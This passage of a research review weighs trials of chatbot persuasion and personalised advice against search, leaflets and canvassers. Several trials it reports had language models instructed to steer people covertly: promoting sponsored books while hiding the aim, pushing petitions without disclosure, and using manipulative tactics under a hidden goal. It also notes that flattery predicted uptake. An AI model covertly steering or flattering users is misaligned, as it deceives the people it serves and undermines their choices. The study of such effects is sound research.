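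A few weeks later, two more groups also used a model that tried to persuade them. One group was warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books were labeled "Sponsored". The other group's model had instructions to hide what it was doing.

The last column of the table shows how well people spotted the promotion. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

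| Group | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval | Spotting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 18.3 to 26.5 | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 22.5 to 31.2 | 3.6% |
| Persuading chat | 61.2% | 56.4 to 65.9 | 17.9% |
| Persuading chat with warning and labels | 55.5% | 50.6 to 60.4 | 35.1% |
| Persuading chat that hid its aim | 40.7% | 35.9 to 45.5 | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The gap between search and the persuading chat is 38.8 percentage points, which splits into two parts:

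effect of the interface = 26.8 − 22.4 = 4.4 points

effect of the aim to persuade = 61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4 points

The first difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.59), but the second was far too large to be due to chance. Almost nine tenths of the gap therefore came from the instruction to persuade. The five models that Salvi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

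The interface could still have an effect. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.6 to 10.4 points for the 4.4-point difference, which includes a relative increase of 30% (6.7 points). Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about ten points. The search engine also listed ten books per page while the chat showed five at a time, so the two groups differed in more than format and back-and-forth.

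### Redirecting a choice and causing one

Everyone in this trial had to choose a book, so the chat could affect only which book they chose. A second decision, whether to keep the book or swap it for $1 in cash, came closer to measuring uptake. Salvi and colleagues predicted that more people would keep the book after a chat than after a search, but found no significant difference. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the group. With about 400 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

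People in the chat groups were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it in the next month.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuading model genuinely convinced people, since those it had steered kept their books as often as everyone else. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40. They can't have been very attached to their choices, so steering them may have been easy. The steering could still matter commercially. If people kept 35% of both sponsored and other books, about 21 in 100 would end up with a sponsored book after the persuading chat, compared with eight after a search.

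The participants believed they would get the books, although a logistical problem later forced the researchers to pay them the retail price instead.

### Would a persuasive page have worked too?

The trial shows that trying to persuade people has a large effect within a chat. It had no group that saw persuasive descriptions on an ordinary search page, so it does not show whether persuasion needs a chat to work.

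An ordinary web page could do much of what the model did. The model's descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than those of other books, and it praised them in superlatives. It gave many of the other books a flat line or two, or added warnings about them. These warnings and flat descriptions were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than anything the model said in the sponsored books' favour. This is only a correlation, because the model chose its tactics in response to each person. Still, an online shop could easily undersell the books it doesn't want to promote.

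The model also linked books to tastes the person had mentioned in the chat, which a fixed page can't do. It did this far more often for sponsored books than for others, and this personalisation was also associated with success, though less strongly than the warnings and flat descriptions were. The 34.4 points therefore partly reflect extra content and tailoring that came with the instruction to persuade.

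### Labels, warnings and hidden aims

Telling people about the promotion did not protect them much. The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not significant. People with the labels were better at identifying the promoted books, but the average score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people can learn a book's status from a label, but that the label doesn't help them see that the chatbot's arguments are slanted.

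Hiding the aim made the model less persuasive, apparently because it had to use its tactics more sparingly. It still steered far more people than the neutral chat did, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. Comparisons with the original persuading chat are slightly less reliable than the others because the groups took part at different times.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) gave people a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 that favoured one of two products. They estimated that 36% would have switched products if the assistant had favoured the other one. The steering again worked on people who noticed it, as well as on the roughly 39% who didn't. The purchase was hypothetical, and no group used a search instead.

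After the book trial, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted and let people reconsider whether to keep theirs. Most of those who had kept their book still did, but the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in each of the persuading groups and by 3.2 points after the neutral chat, and barely changed after a search. This looks like reactance, and it suggests that people mind hidden promotion more when it comes from a conversation partner than from a list of results.

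### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions, which they were free not to do. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. The software assigned each person a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the welfare of pigs. A language model then chatted with them for about seven minutes, with instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

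The chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, or about one additional signature for every eight chats, and by 19.7 points in the second, or about one for every five. In the first experiment, the chat also led people to give an average of eight pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and made them 11.3 percentage points less likely to redirect money they had raised for it to another charity.

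The comparison group chatted with a model about an unrelated subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. They could also sign the petition, but nobody had argued for it. The experiments therefore show that a persuasive chat produces more signatures than no argument. They don't show whether it produces more than an email or web page making the same case, and they don't isolate the effect of any of the five parts of a conversation.

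Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also reviewed other petition experiments and found their effects similar to or larger than those of many canvassing and messaging campaigns. This is weak evidence for an advantage over text, because the petitions and the people differed. Participants in these experiments were also paid for their attention, unlike most people who get a campaign email.

### Changing minds and changing actions

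The same experiments measured people's support for the petition before and after the chat, so the researchers could check whether the chats that changed support the most also produced the most signatures. They found no sign of this. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

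These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few combinations. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a fairly strong relationship could exist undetected. The strategies also differed little in their effects on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

The results for one strategy, supplying facts and evidence, are more convincing. In the large British study of political opinions, models that used it changed the most minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used the same strategy here, and it again did very well on attitudes. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions, but it did no better at getting signatures. In the second experiment, it was the least effective of the eight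 strategies at getting people to sign.

| Strategy in the second experiment | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | +23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | +21.2 |
| Getting people to agree to increasingly specific commitments | +20.6 |
| Facts and evidence about the issue | +16.2 |

Even the weakest strategy had a large effect, and the best strategy's effect was only 7.5 points larger. Most of the effect seems to come from something all the chats had in common, perhaps that each held a person's attention for several minutes and asked for a specific act. This fits evidence from elections, where asking people to vote had a clear effect on turnout but praising a candidate to existing supporters did not.

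Chats in which people said they learned more changed their attitudes more (*r* = 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but there was no such relationship between reported learning and signing.

The split makes it risky to predict uptake from the persuasion trials. A chat's advantage over a short message may come partly from its extra facts. If facts matter less for action, the advantage might be smaller for actions than for opinions. But it might be larger, because a chat can ask for a commitment and respond to the answer. Finding out would require giving a third group a written appeal to sign the petition.

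### People who already agreed

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also compared people who had supported the petition from the start with everyone else. The effects on action were concentrated among the initial supporters, and the effects on attitudes among the others. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result matches the difference between mobilising voters who already agree and converting those who don't.

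The same pattern would appear if the chat influenced everyone equally, so it doesn't show that supporters are easier to influence. Suppose that people sign when their inclination passes some threshold, and that inclination follows a bell curve within each group. The average supporter starts half a standard deviation below the threshold and the average non-supporter starts two below it. A chat then raises everyone's inclination by half a standard deviation.

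| Group | Sign without the chat | Sign after the chat | Additional signatures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 31% | 50% | 19 points | 1.6 |
| Non-supporters | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |

The chat adds far more signatures among supporters because more of them were already close to signing. But it almost triples signing among non-supporters, so they look more susceptible when the effect is measured as a ratio.

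For a harmful act, nearly everyone is far below the threshold, so a push of the same size would cause very few additional acts across the population, mostly among people already near the threshold. In the example, a chat also pushes everyone in the same direction, but a chatbot that objects to a harmful plan could push people away from the threshold.

### Raising money against professional fundraisers

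*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and the model Claude Opus 4.6 each held text chats with members of the public, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Afterwards, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

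People gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI, and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than people who had an unrelated chat. The AI's effect was a little over three times as large as the canvassers' (an earlier version of the paper put it at nearly three times). This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is more certain (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI, so much of its advantage came from larger donations.

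Both groups had a conversation, so this trial can't show whether conversation works better than text. The groups differed in who wrote the replies and what the replies contained. The canvassers also had to type, though much of their professional experience was with other kinds of conversation.

The amount of content may explain much of the gap. In related experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered almost immediately, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and response speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. They didn't repeat this test with donations.

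In the donation trial, the AI gave people facts about what a donation would achieve rather than how serious the problem was, so the trial's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak results for facts in the petition experiments. Someone who already thinks child poverty is terrible may learn little from more statistics about it, but may still wonder whether donating a pound would help.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers.

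### Two vaccination trials with different answers

Vaccination takes more effort than a signature or a small donation. Two trials tested chatbots that encouraged parents to have their children vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancers. The trials' results seem to contradict each other.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with parents of girls in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province. The researchers gave parents in half the classes, chosen at random, access to a chatbot for two weeks. It ran on GPT-4 and took its facts from a database that public health experts had checked. The other parents got usual care, which was whatever local promotion of the vaccine was already under way. By the end, 92 of 1,294 parents in the chatbot group (7.1%) had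 had their daughter vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 25 of 1,377 (1.8%) in the other group.

Most of these were appointments. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the usual-care group, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Parents reported the appointments themselves, and they knew whether they had been given a chatbot. Still, there was good reason to count appointments, because the most popular version of the vaccine was in short supply and families often had to wait six months or more for it.

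Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to get no message, read their government's public health materials, or chat with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Immediately afterwards, parents who had read the materials were more likely than those who got no message to say they would vaccinate (*d* = 0.53). The chatbot had a similar effect in its usual style (*d* = 0.48) and a smaller effect when it wrote shorter, more conversational replies (*d* = 0.33). After 45 days, only the written materials still affected intentions. None of the treatments increased the share of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

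*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial, shows that the comparison was unusually fair. The official materials contained 589 to 680 words, and the chatbots wrote an average of 623. Parents had to spend at least three minutes on either. Both encouraged vaccination, so the main differences were format, back-and-forth and the choice of facts. The report also found that neither the chatbots nor the materials increased two immediate acts, donating to an immunisation charity and clicking through to book a vaccine at a pharmacy.

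This is good evidence that conversation has no general advantage in changing intentions. It is weaker evidence about actions, because a trial can't rank two treatments when neither has a detectable effect. *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (Penn Engineering, 2026) suggests that 45 days may have been too short and that parents also face obstacles such as time, money and access to a doctor.

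### Why the chatbot seemed to work in China

The trials differ most obviously in their comparison groups. Hou and colleagues compared a chatbot with nothing new, so their trial can't show whether a leaflet would have done as well. Sehgal and colleagues would also have reported that chatbots worked, at least on immediate intentions, if they had left out the written materials. They describe another trial in which a chatbot beat an official brochure by about four points out of 100 on parents' intentions. Parents in that trial had to spend only one minute on the brochure, while the chats averaged 12 minutes.

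The comparison group can't fully explain why the trials' results differed, because the chatbots in the Western trial failed to increase vaccination even compared with no message. The length of time parents had access to the chatbot probably matters too. Chinese parents could return to it for two weeks, although their typical session lasted 2.9 minutes, no longer than the Western minimum, and Sehgal and colleagues followed parents for longer. Coordinators also sent the Chinese parents the link again every four days, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have increased interest in the vaccine by themselves. Adding a group that got reminders with a link to a leaflet would have tested this.

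The parents also differed in how willing they were to vaccinate at the start. In China, 74% of those in the chatbot group were already willing to vaccinate their daughters. In the Western trial, parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating at an average of 28 out of 100. If chats mostly prompt action in people already inclined to act, as the petition experiments suggest, the Chinese parents were much easier to mobilise. The Chinese chatbot also told parents where to get the vaccine and how to book it.

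Hou and colleagues also found a difference between attitudes and actions. Willingness to vaccinate did not rise in the chatbot group relative to the other group, even though the researchers counted every parent who had made an appointment as strongly willing. But 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. The chatbot may have helped willing parents act without persuading the unwilling ones. Some parents may also have acted because of what a doctor or nurse told them.

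### A persuading chat against one-sided cards

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also measured what people did, and used a stronger comparison than an unrelated chat. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions about public policy, finance and health. Some participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds while it argued for one side. Others turned over information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action in principle and then commit real money.

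The model had a hidden goal in every chat. In one version, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in another they told it to pursue the goal without inventing facts or deceiving anyone. The second version is closer to an ordinary comparison between a persuasive conversation and a persuasive text. Neither version isolates the effect of the back-and-forth, because the model could add arguments that weren't on the cards.

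Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries, so a chat's advantage over text in one setting is a poor guide to its advantage in another. The model was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative tactics more often, so counting those tactics in transcripts is an unreliable way to predict what users will do.

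### Chatbots and people's usual sources for medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that only answered questions, as most people's chatbots do, whereas most of the chatbots above were meant to persuade. Its 1,298 British adult participants imagined having a set of symptoms at home and decided what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth could use whatever they normally would, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

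People with chatbots chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the fourth group's rate. The fourth group's odds of naming a medical condition that could explain the symptoms were 1.76 times as high as those of people with chatbots.

When the researchers gave the models the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In the chats with users, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. Users then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Many people therefore didn't use correct information that the chatbot had given them, which is evidence against the idea that users simply do what it says. Choosing was difficult, though, because only about a third of the conditions that the chatbots suggested were correct.

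The decisions were hypothetical, and all three models are old. Newer ones may ask better questions and make fewer mistakes. The trial also measured whether people chose the right action, not whether they were more willing to act. A chatbot could lead more people to choose hospital, some correctly and some needlessly, without changing overall accuracy. GPT-4o users chose slightly more urgent care than the fourth group, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

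### Results by comparison group

The table puts the trials with the closest equivalents to search or text first, and those whose comparison groups got no equivalent information last.

| Comparison group | Trial and type of chat | Act | Result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Salvi and colleagues, neutral chat | Choosing a sponsored book | 26.8% with chat, 22.4% with search; not significant | Format, back-and-forth and number of books shown |
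| Usual sources, mostly search | Bean and colleagues, chat that answered questions | Hypothetical medical decision | No significant difference in accuracy | Format, back-and-forth and content |
| Official written materials | Sehgal and colleagues, persuading chat | Vaccinating a child | Neither raised vaccination | Format, back-and-forth and choice of facts |
| One-sided cards | Akbulut and colleagues, persuading chat | Committing to an action or committing money | Chat could change behaviour; results varied by subject and country | Format, back-and-forth, content and, in one version, manipulative tactics |
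| Neutral chat | Salvi and colleagues, persuading chat | Choosing a sponsored book | 61.2% with persuasion, 26.8% without | Aim to persuade, with the content and tailoring it brought |
| Professional canvassers | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, persuading chat | Donating from a £1 bonus | 14.7 pence more with AI | Who wrote the replies, and their content |
| Unrelated chat | Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, persuading chat | Signing a petition | 12.8 and 19.7 points more | Everything about the appeal |
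| Usual care | Hou and colleagues, chatbot promoting a vaccine | Vaccinating a daughter or booking an appointment | 7.1% with chatbot, 1.8% without | Everything about the chatbot, plus reminders |

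## Personalised messages and personalised chatbots

The persuading model in the book trial linked sponsored titles to people's tastes, but it also used other tactics, so the trial couldn't show how much this matching contributed. Health researchers have tested the effect of matching messages to individuals for decades, mostly with letters and leaflets. They call it tailoring when a message is fitted to data about one person. For example, a smoker might fill in a questionnaire and get a letter that a computer has assembled from paragraphs matching the answers. When a chatbot fits its replies to such data, it is usually called personalisation.

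### Why tailoring should work

*Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication*, a review of 23 studies, distinguishes tailoring from targeting. Tailored programmes mention the person's own details, comment on their answers and choose content to suit them, while targeted programmes give the same message to everyone in a group, such as women over 50. Most of the programmes in the review were based on the idea that people change in stages. For example, someone who had never thought about exercising would get reasons to start, and someone who already ran twice a week would get help to keep it up.

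The usual explanation for why tailoring should work is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. According to the model, people think hard about a message only if they have a reason to and are able to. Otherwise they rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Personal relevance gives them a reason, so a smoker with asthma will probably read a paragraph about asthma more carefully than one about lung disease in general. Opinions formed through careful thought should also last longer and influence behaviour more often. Tailoring also removes material that doesn't apply, so people have less to read and less reason to think the leaflet is meant for someone else.

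The model also implies that tailoring can backfire. People read a message more carefully when it is relevant to them, so tailoring should make strong arguments more persuasive but weak ones less so.

Early results favoured tailored messages. *How effective is tailored print communication?* reports that people remembered tailored material better than similar untailored material, read more of it and found it more relevant or credible. In six of eight comparisons, more people changed their behaviour after getting the tailored version. But the number of successful studies doesn't measure how large the effect is.

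### Small effects on health behaviour

Several meta-analyses have since estimated the size of the effect. Noar, Benac and Harris (2007), in *Does tailoring matter?*, pooled studies of printed material. Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010) covered computer-tailored feedback delivered on paper, by phone or on a screen. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* summarises their results. Lustria and colleagues (2013) looked at web-based programmes. The last column of the table converts each result to a correlation.

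| Meta-analysis | Studies | People | Result | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noar and colleagues | 57 | 58,454 | *r* = 0.074 for health behaviour | 0.07 |
| Krebs and colleagues | 88 | 106,243 | 56% had regular mammograms, against 50% without tailoring | 0.06 |
| Lustria and colleagues | 40 | 20,180 | *d* = 0.139 straight afterwards, 0.158 at follow-up | 0.07 to 0.08 |

The three results are close to one another. It is easier to judge their size as a number of people, but this requires an assumption about how many people change overall. If the tailored and untailored groups are equally large and the outcome is simply whether someone changes, then:

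difference between the groups = 2 × *r* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of people who change across both groups together. If half of people change, a correlation of 0.074 means a difference of 7.4 percentage points, so about 54 in 100 people change with tailored material and 46 in 100 without it. If only a tenth change, the difference is 4.4 points, or about 12 in 100 with tailored material and 8 in 100 without it.

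Even this small effect may come partly from getting any material at all. Noar and colleagues found that the effect depended on what the comparison group received. The summary of Krebs's meta-analysis describes its comparison groups as untailored, but *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* lists it among the reviews whose comparison groups got no active treatment. If one group gets a tailored letter and the other gets nothing, the groups differ in both information and tailoring.

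Krebs and colleagues found no significant difference between tailored advice delivered in print, by computer and by automated phone call. That counts against the idea that such advice needs an interactive medium, although none of those programmes allowed open conversation.

### Matching messages to motives

Fitting a message to people's motives seems to work better than fitting it to their age or habits. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 people. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress networking to people who want to make contacts, and the benefits to society to people who want to help. Matched messages had an average effect of *r* = 0.20, more than twice that of ordinary tailoring.

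This figure probably overstates what a chatbot could gain by knowing someone's motives. It combines attitudes and intentions with behaviour. The effect was also larger when researchers had created the motive during the experiment than when they had measured an existing one, and a chatbot has to work with existing motives.

Another problem is that many of these experiments compared a matched message with one that clashed with the person's motives, so the difference could come from the matched message helping or the clashing one doing harm. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) separated the two effects by adding neutral messages. In an experiment with 1,101 Americans, an appeal to the other side's political values lost more support than an appeal to the person's own values gained. In another, with 689 people, messages about volunteering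 did worse when they conflicted with people's reasons for volunteering, and worse still when those reasons were important to them.

Much of the benefit of matching may therefore come from avoiding putting people off, and a neutral message can avoid that too. An encyclopaedia entry or an official health page is usually fairly neutral, so a chatbot that appeals to the right motive may do only slightly better, and one that guesses the wrong motive could do worse.

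### Debates with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of a personalised chatbot, measured opinions. Its 900 participants debated online with either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the experimental groups, the opponent also received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 with these facts and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, it had no statistically significant advantage over people.

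The 64.4% compares a human with a version of GPT-4 that had personal data, so it includes any difference between GPT-4 and people as well as the effect of the data. Many accounts wrongly treat it as proof that personal data makes chatbots persuasive. Only a direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4, with and without the data, could show that the data mattered. It isn't enough that one version's result was statistically significant and the other's wasn't. In the much larger British study of political opinions, personal data added less than half a point out of 100.

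*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Matz and colleagues that found a clearer benefit from written messages. ChatGPT tailored messages to people's psychological profiles, including their personality traits. People judged these messages more persuasive than generic ones and were willing to pay or donate more. Willingness to pay or donate is closer to behaviour than an opinion is, but it doesn't show that people would actually do so.

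### Following advice about one's own life

Most people who give a chatbot personal details want help with a problem, not a debate. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied this use in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 British adults, who each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about possible problems, such as whether they slept badly or felt that colleagues treated them unfairly. Most then discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned about a ninth to talk about a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

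The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. Half of the groups with a personal problem had a chatbot with access to personal data, including demographic details and questionnaire answers.

| Conversation | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| A hobby or interest | 59.5% |
| A personal problem, all versions | 75.6% |
| A personal problem, without the personal data | 73.6% |
| A personal problem, with the personal data | 77.7% |

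The data raised the share who followed the advice by 4.1 percentage points, or about one more person in 24. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to about 8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about one more person in 12. Expressed as a correlation, the estimate is about 0.05, slightly lower than the correlations for tailored health material.

Of the three variations, only personal data reliably made a difference. Neither instructions to give specific, practical advice nor instructions that stressed safety had a detectable effect on whether people followed the advice. The result for practical advice is surprising because planning prompts had raised both turnout and flu vaccination. Perhaps GPT-4o gave so much practical advice by default that asking for more changed little.

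### Advice with higher stakes

Luettgau and colleagues also asked whether people were more careful when more was at stake. They used a language model to rate the main advice in each conversation by how serious its consequences would be, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people said they had followed advice rated high-stakes, and the researchers found no clear relationship between the stakes and whether people followed the advice. They conclude that users don't adjust their reliance on a chatbot to the possible consequences.

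That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The stakes weren't randomly assigned, since people chose their own problems and steered their own conversations. The researchers say most participants discussed issues with relatively low stakes. Few people could change careers within three weeks, so someone who reports following advice to do so may only have updated a CV.

Severity did seem to matter. People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice, and those with the most severe problems were the least likely, although 62% of them still said they had followed it. Another model screened every reply and replaced any it flagged as potentially harmful, so the trial shows how readily people follow advice that is mostly sensible.

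### Self-report and the missing search group

Nobody checked what participants had actually done. They may have misremembered, or said yes because it seemed to be the answer the researchers wanted. A 20-minute conversation also produces many suggestions, and someone who tried just one could reasonably say they had followed the advice. Others may have already planned to do what the chatbot suggested, since they had chosen a problem they wanted to work on.

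These weaknesses affect the 75.6% figure much more than the comparison between the versions with and without personal data. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the difference between the groups changes little. But the comparison would be biased if people who felt the chatbot knew them were more eager to give a pleasing answer.

Even in the hobby group, almost 60% of people said they had followed advice from a chat that wasn't about a problem. The share was 16.1 points higher among people who had a problem to solve, but both groups had a conversation with the same model, so conversation can't explain the difference.

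A search group would have made the trial far more useful for judging the availability argument. Someone who looks up how to sleep better and reads a health service's page may also stop drinking coffee in the afternoon, and people who searched might report such changes as often as those who used the chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues had already used a search group in an experiment on political knowledge, in which people who talked to a chatbot learned as much as people who searched the internet.

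The transcripts give weaker evidence on whether back-and-forth matters. Luettgau and colleagues combined the number of messages each person sent with the number of questions and objections they raised. People who scored higher on this measure were not detectably more likely to follow the advice. If people acted because their objections were answered, one might expect higher scorers to do so more often, though people who object a lot may also be harder to convince. The chatbot's sycophancy as a whole didn't predict whether people followed the advice either, but in an unplanned analysis of its components, flattery and attempts to win the user's approval did.

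### Five days of relationship advice

In a trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues found that personalisation initially had the opposite effect. Their analysis covers 992 people who talked to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation.

One group's chatbot started afresh every day. The second group's chatbot received a summary of the earlier conversations. The third group's chatbot received a profile based on a survey that typically took 26 minutes and covered the person's job, health, values, hobbies and recent life events. The second and third groups both rated their chatbot as substantially more personalised than the first group did.

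After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. The researchers call this "advice uptake", but it measures intention, because nobody recorded whether participants acted on the advice. On the first day, the rating was 0.34 points lower in the memory group (*d* = −0.35) and 0.39 points lower in the survey group (*d* = −0.41) than in the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues calculated *d* using a narrower measure of variation than usual, one that leaves out lasting differences between people, so these effects look larger beside those of tailored leaflets than they would with the usual measure.

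Willingness to act then rose in every group. Without personalisation, it rose by about 0.08 points per session, or roughly 0.3 points over the five days. It rose faster in the survey group, whose gap with the non-personalised group roughly halved. The memory group's gap shrank less, and its rate of increase did not differ significantly from the non-personalised group's. Neither personalised group appears to have overtaken the non-personalised one.

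People also felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful as the days went by, whether or not it was personalised. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drives several of the changes over time more than personalisation does. That is clearly true of closeness, competence and usefulness, but willingness to act increased over the five days by about as much as the groups differed on the first day.

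Exposure may not explain the whole increase. The first topic on the researchers' list was an ideal relationship, and the last was a difficult conversation the person needed to have. If everyone worked through the topics in that order, the later sessions would have produced advice easier to act on.

One task at the end of the study measured behaviour. People had to list up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip, with money at stake, and could take suggestions from an AI, some of which were physically impossible. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted about half a plausible suggestion more on average, but this was one of many unplanned comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

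### Reactance or a different prompt

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the low ratings on the first day reflect reactance. Petrova (2026) explains the theory of reactance in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*. People value their freedom to choose how they behave. When a message seems to take that freedom away, they feel threatened and become harder to persuade. Orders such as "you must" typically trigger this reaction.

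The theory has to be extended slightly to cover personalised chatbots, because they need not give orders. In Akbulut and colleagues' version, a chatbot that seems to know someone before the two have built rapport may come across as intrusive or presumptuous, which makes its advice less welcome. The resistance fades as people get used to the chatbot.

The memory group's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. On the first day, its chatbot had no earlier conversations to use, so it had no more information about the person than the ordinary chatbot did. Yet its ratings were almost as low as those of the chatbot with a detailed profile.

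On the first day, the two personalised chatbots still differed from the ordinary one in their instructions, which were much longer and said that very few replies should be generic. The instructions also told them to match the user's tone and avoid escalating the emotion. The memory group's instructions said that the user's personal context was available, although there was none yet. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these differences may explain the first session's results. A model instructed to personalise its replies without any information about the user might give vaguer or odder advice.

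Reactance could still have contributed in the survey group, where the chatbot did have a profile, but the evidence for it is weak. At the end of the study, neither personalised group found the chatbot significantly creepier or regretted sharing information significantly more than the ordinary group did, though feelings of intrusion on the first day could have faded by then. The differences in willingness to act also came from an exploratory analysis, without the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers applied to their main outcomes.

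Luettgau and colleagues used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one ended with a block of personal information, so any difference between the groups should come from that information. They also asked participants weeks later what they had done, instead of asking on the same day what they intended to do. Their result is therefore a better guide than the DeepMind trial to the effect of personal information itself. The DeepMind trial suggests that instructions to personalise can change a chatbot's advice in other ways.

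### Stored data and the question a person asks

Using personal data seems to make people only slightly more likely to follow advice. The best estimate from a chatbot trial is about four more people in 100, based on self-reports, and the true effect could be close to zero. Decades of research on tailored health material suggest an effect of similar size. An effect that small would matter to a company with a billion users, but it can't explain much of why so many people said they followed GPT-4o's advice.

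These estimates measure only part of what "personalisation" suggests. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, even the chatbots without personal data received the topic, a question about it and the participant's own answer, and then had 20 minutes to learn more. Someone who wrote that they had slept badly since starting night shifts would get advice about night shifts from either version. The personalised version also received background data, such as the person's age or their scores on a well-being questionnaire.

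The ordinary chatbot in the DeepMind trial also responded to what people told it during that day's session. Both trials therefore compared a chatbot that used only what a person had just said with one that also had information from elsewhere. Neither trial had a group whose chatbot gave everyone the same advice regardless of what they said, so neither could measure the benefit of simply answering a person's question.

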